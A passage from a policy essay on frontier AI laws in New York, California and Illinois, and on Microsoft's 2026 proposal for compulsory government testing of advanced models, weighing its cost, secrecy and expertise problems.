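New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, the same as California's maximum for each violation. Such fines are trivial for the largest developers, so the laws probably depend more on publicity than on punishment. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a developer breaking its own framework in California. Companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague ones are harder to break.

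In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and others defend California's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. That makes sense while nobody knows which rules work best, but the state needs people who can check those claims. Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit every year.

### Compulsory government testing

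In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Developers would still run their own tests, and qualified outsiders would check those tests, with more scrutiny as the risk grows. Microsoft argues that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. This argument is strong for weapons and cyberattacks, where much of what officials know about attackers is secret. Microsoft would carry little of the burden at first, since the strongest models mostly come from other companies.

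*Cost* is the easiest objection to answer. A 20-business-day test is expensive if a finished model sits idle, but companies often use their models in-house for weeks or months before release, and officials could test them then. Microsoft's proposal also covers only frontier models, which spares smaller developers. A delay would still hurt a company whose foreign competitors faced no test, which is partly why Microsoft wants countries to recognise one another's results.

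*Secrecy* is harder to deal with, because good testers need a version of the model without its safeguards, along with its unedited reasoning, and a leak of either could help criminals or competitors. Officials can reduce the danger by testing on the developer's computers instead of holding a copy of the weights. But the public would have to trust results it could not see. Anthropic has already redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful, and a government could withhold more.

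*Expertise* is the most serious constraint for now. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as the example to follow, because it pays technical staff well above normal government rates, hires quickly and sends recruiters to California. Microsoft suggests that governments build on methods the industry already uses. This would save time, but officials who borrow a developer's tests may also miss what the developer missed.

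A test before release would also come too late for some dangers of internal use, and would miss models never meant for customers. Legislators could avoid both problems by requiring the test once a model reaches a set level of ability, or before a company's staff begin to use it widely.
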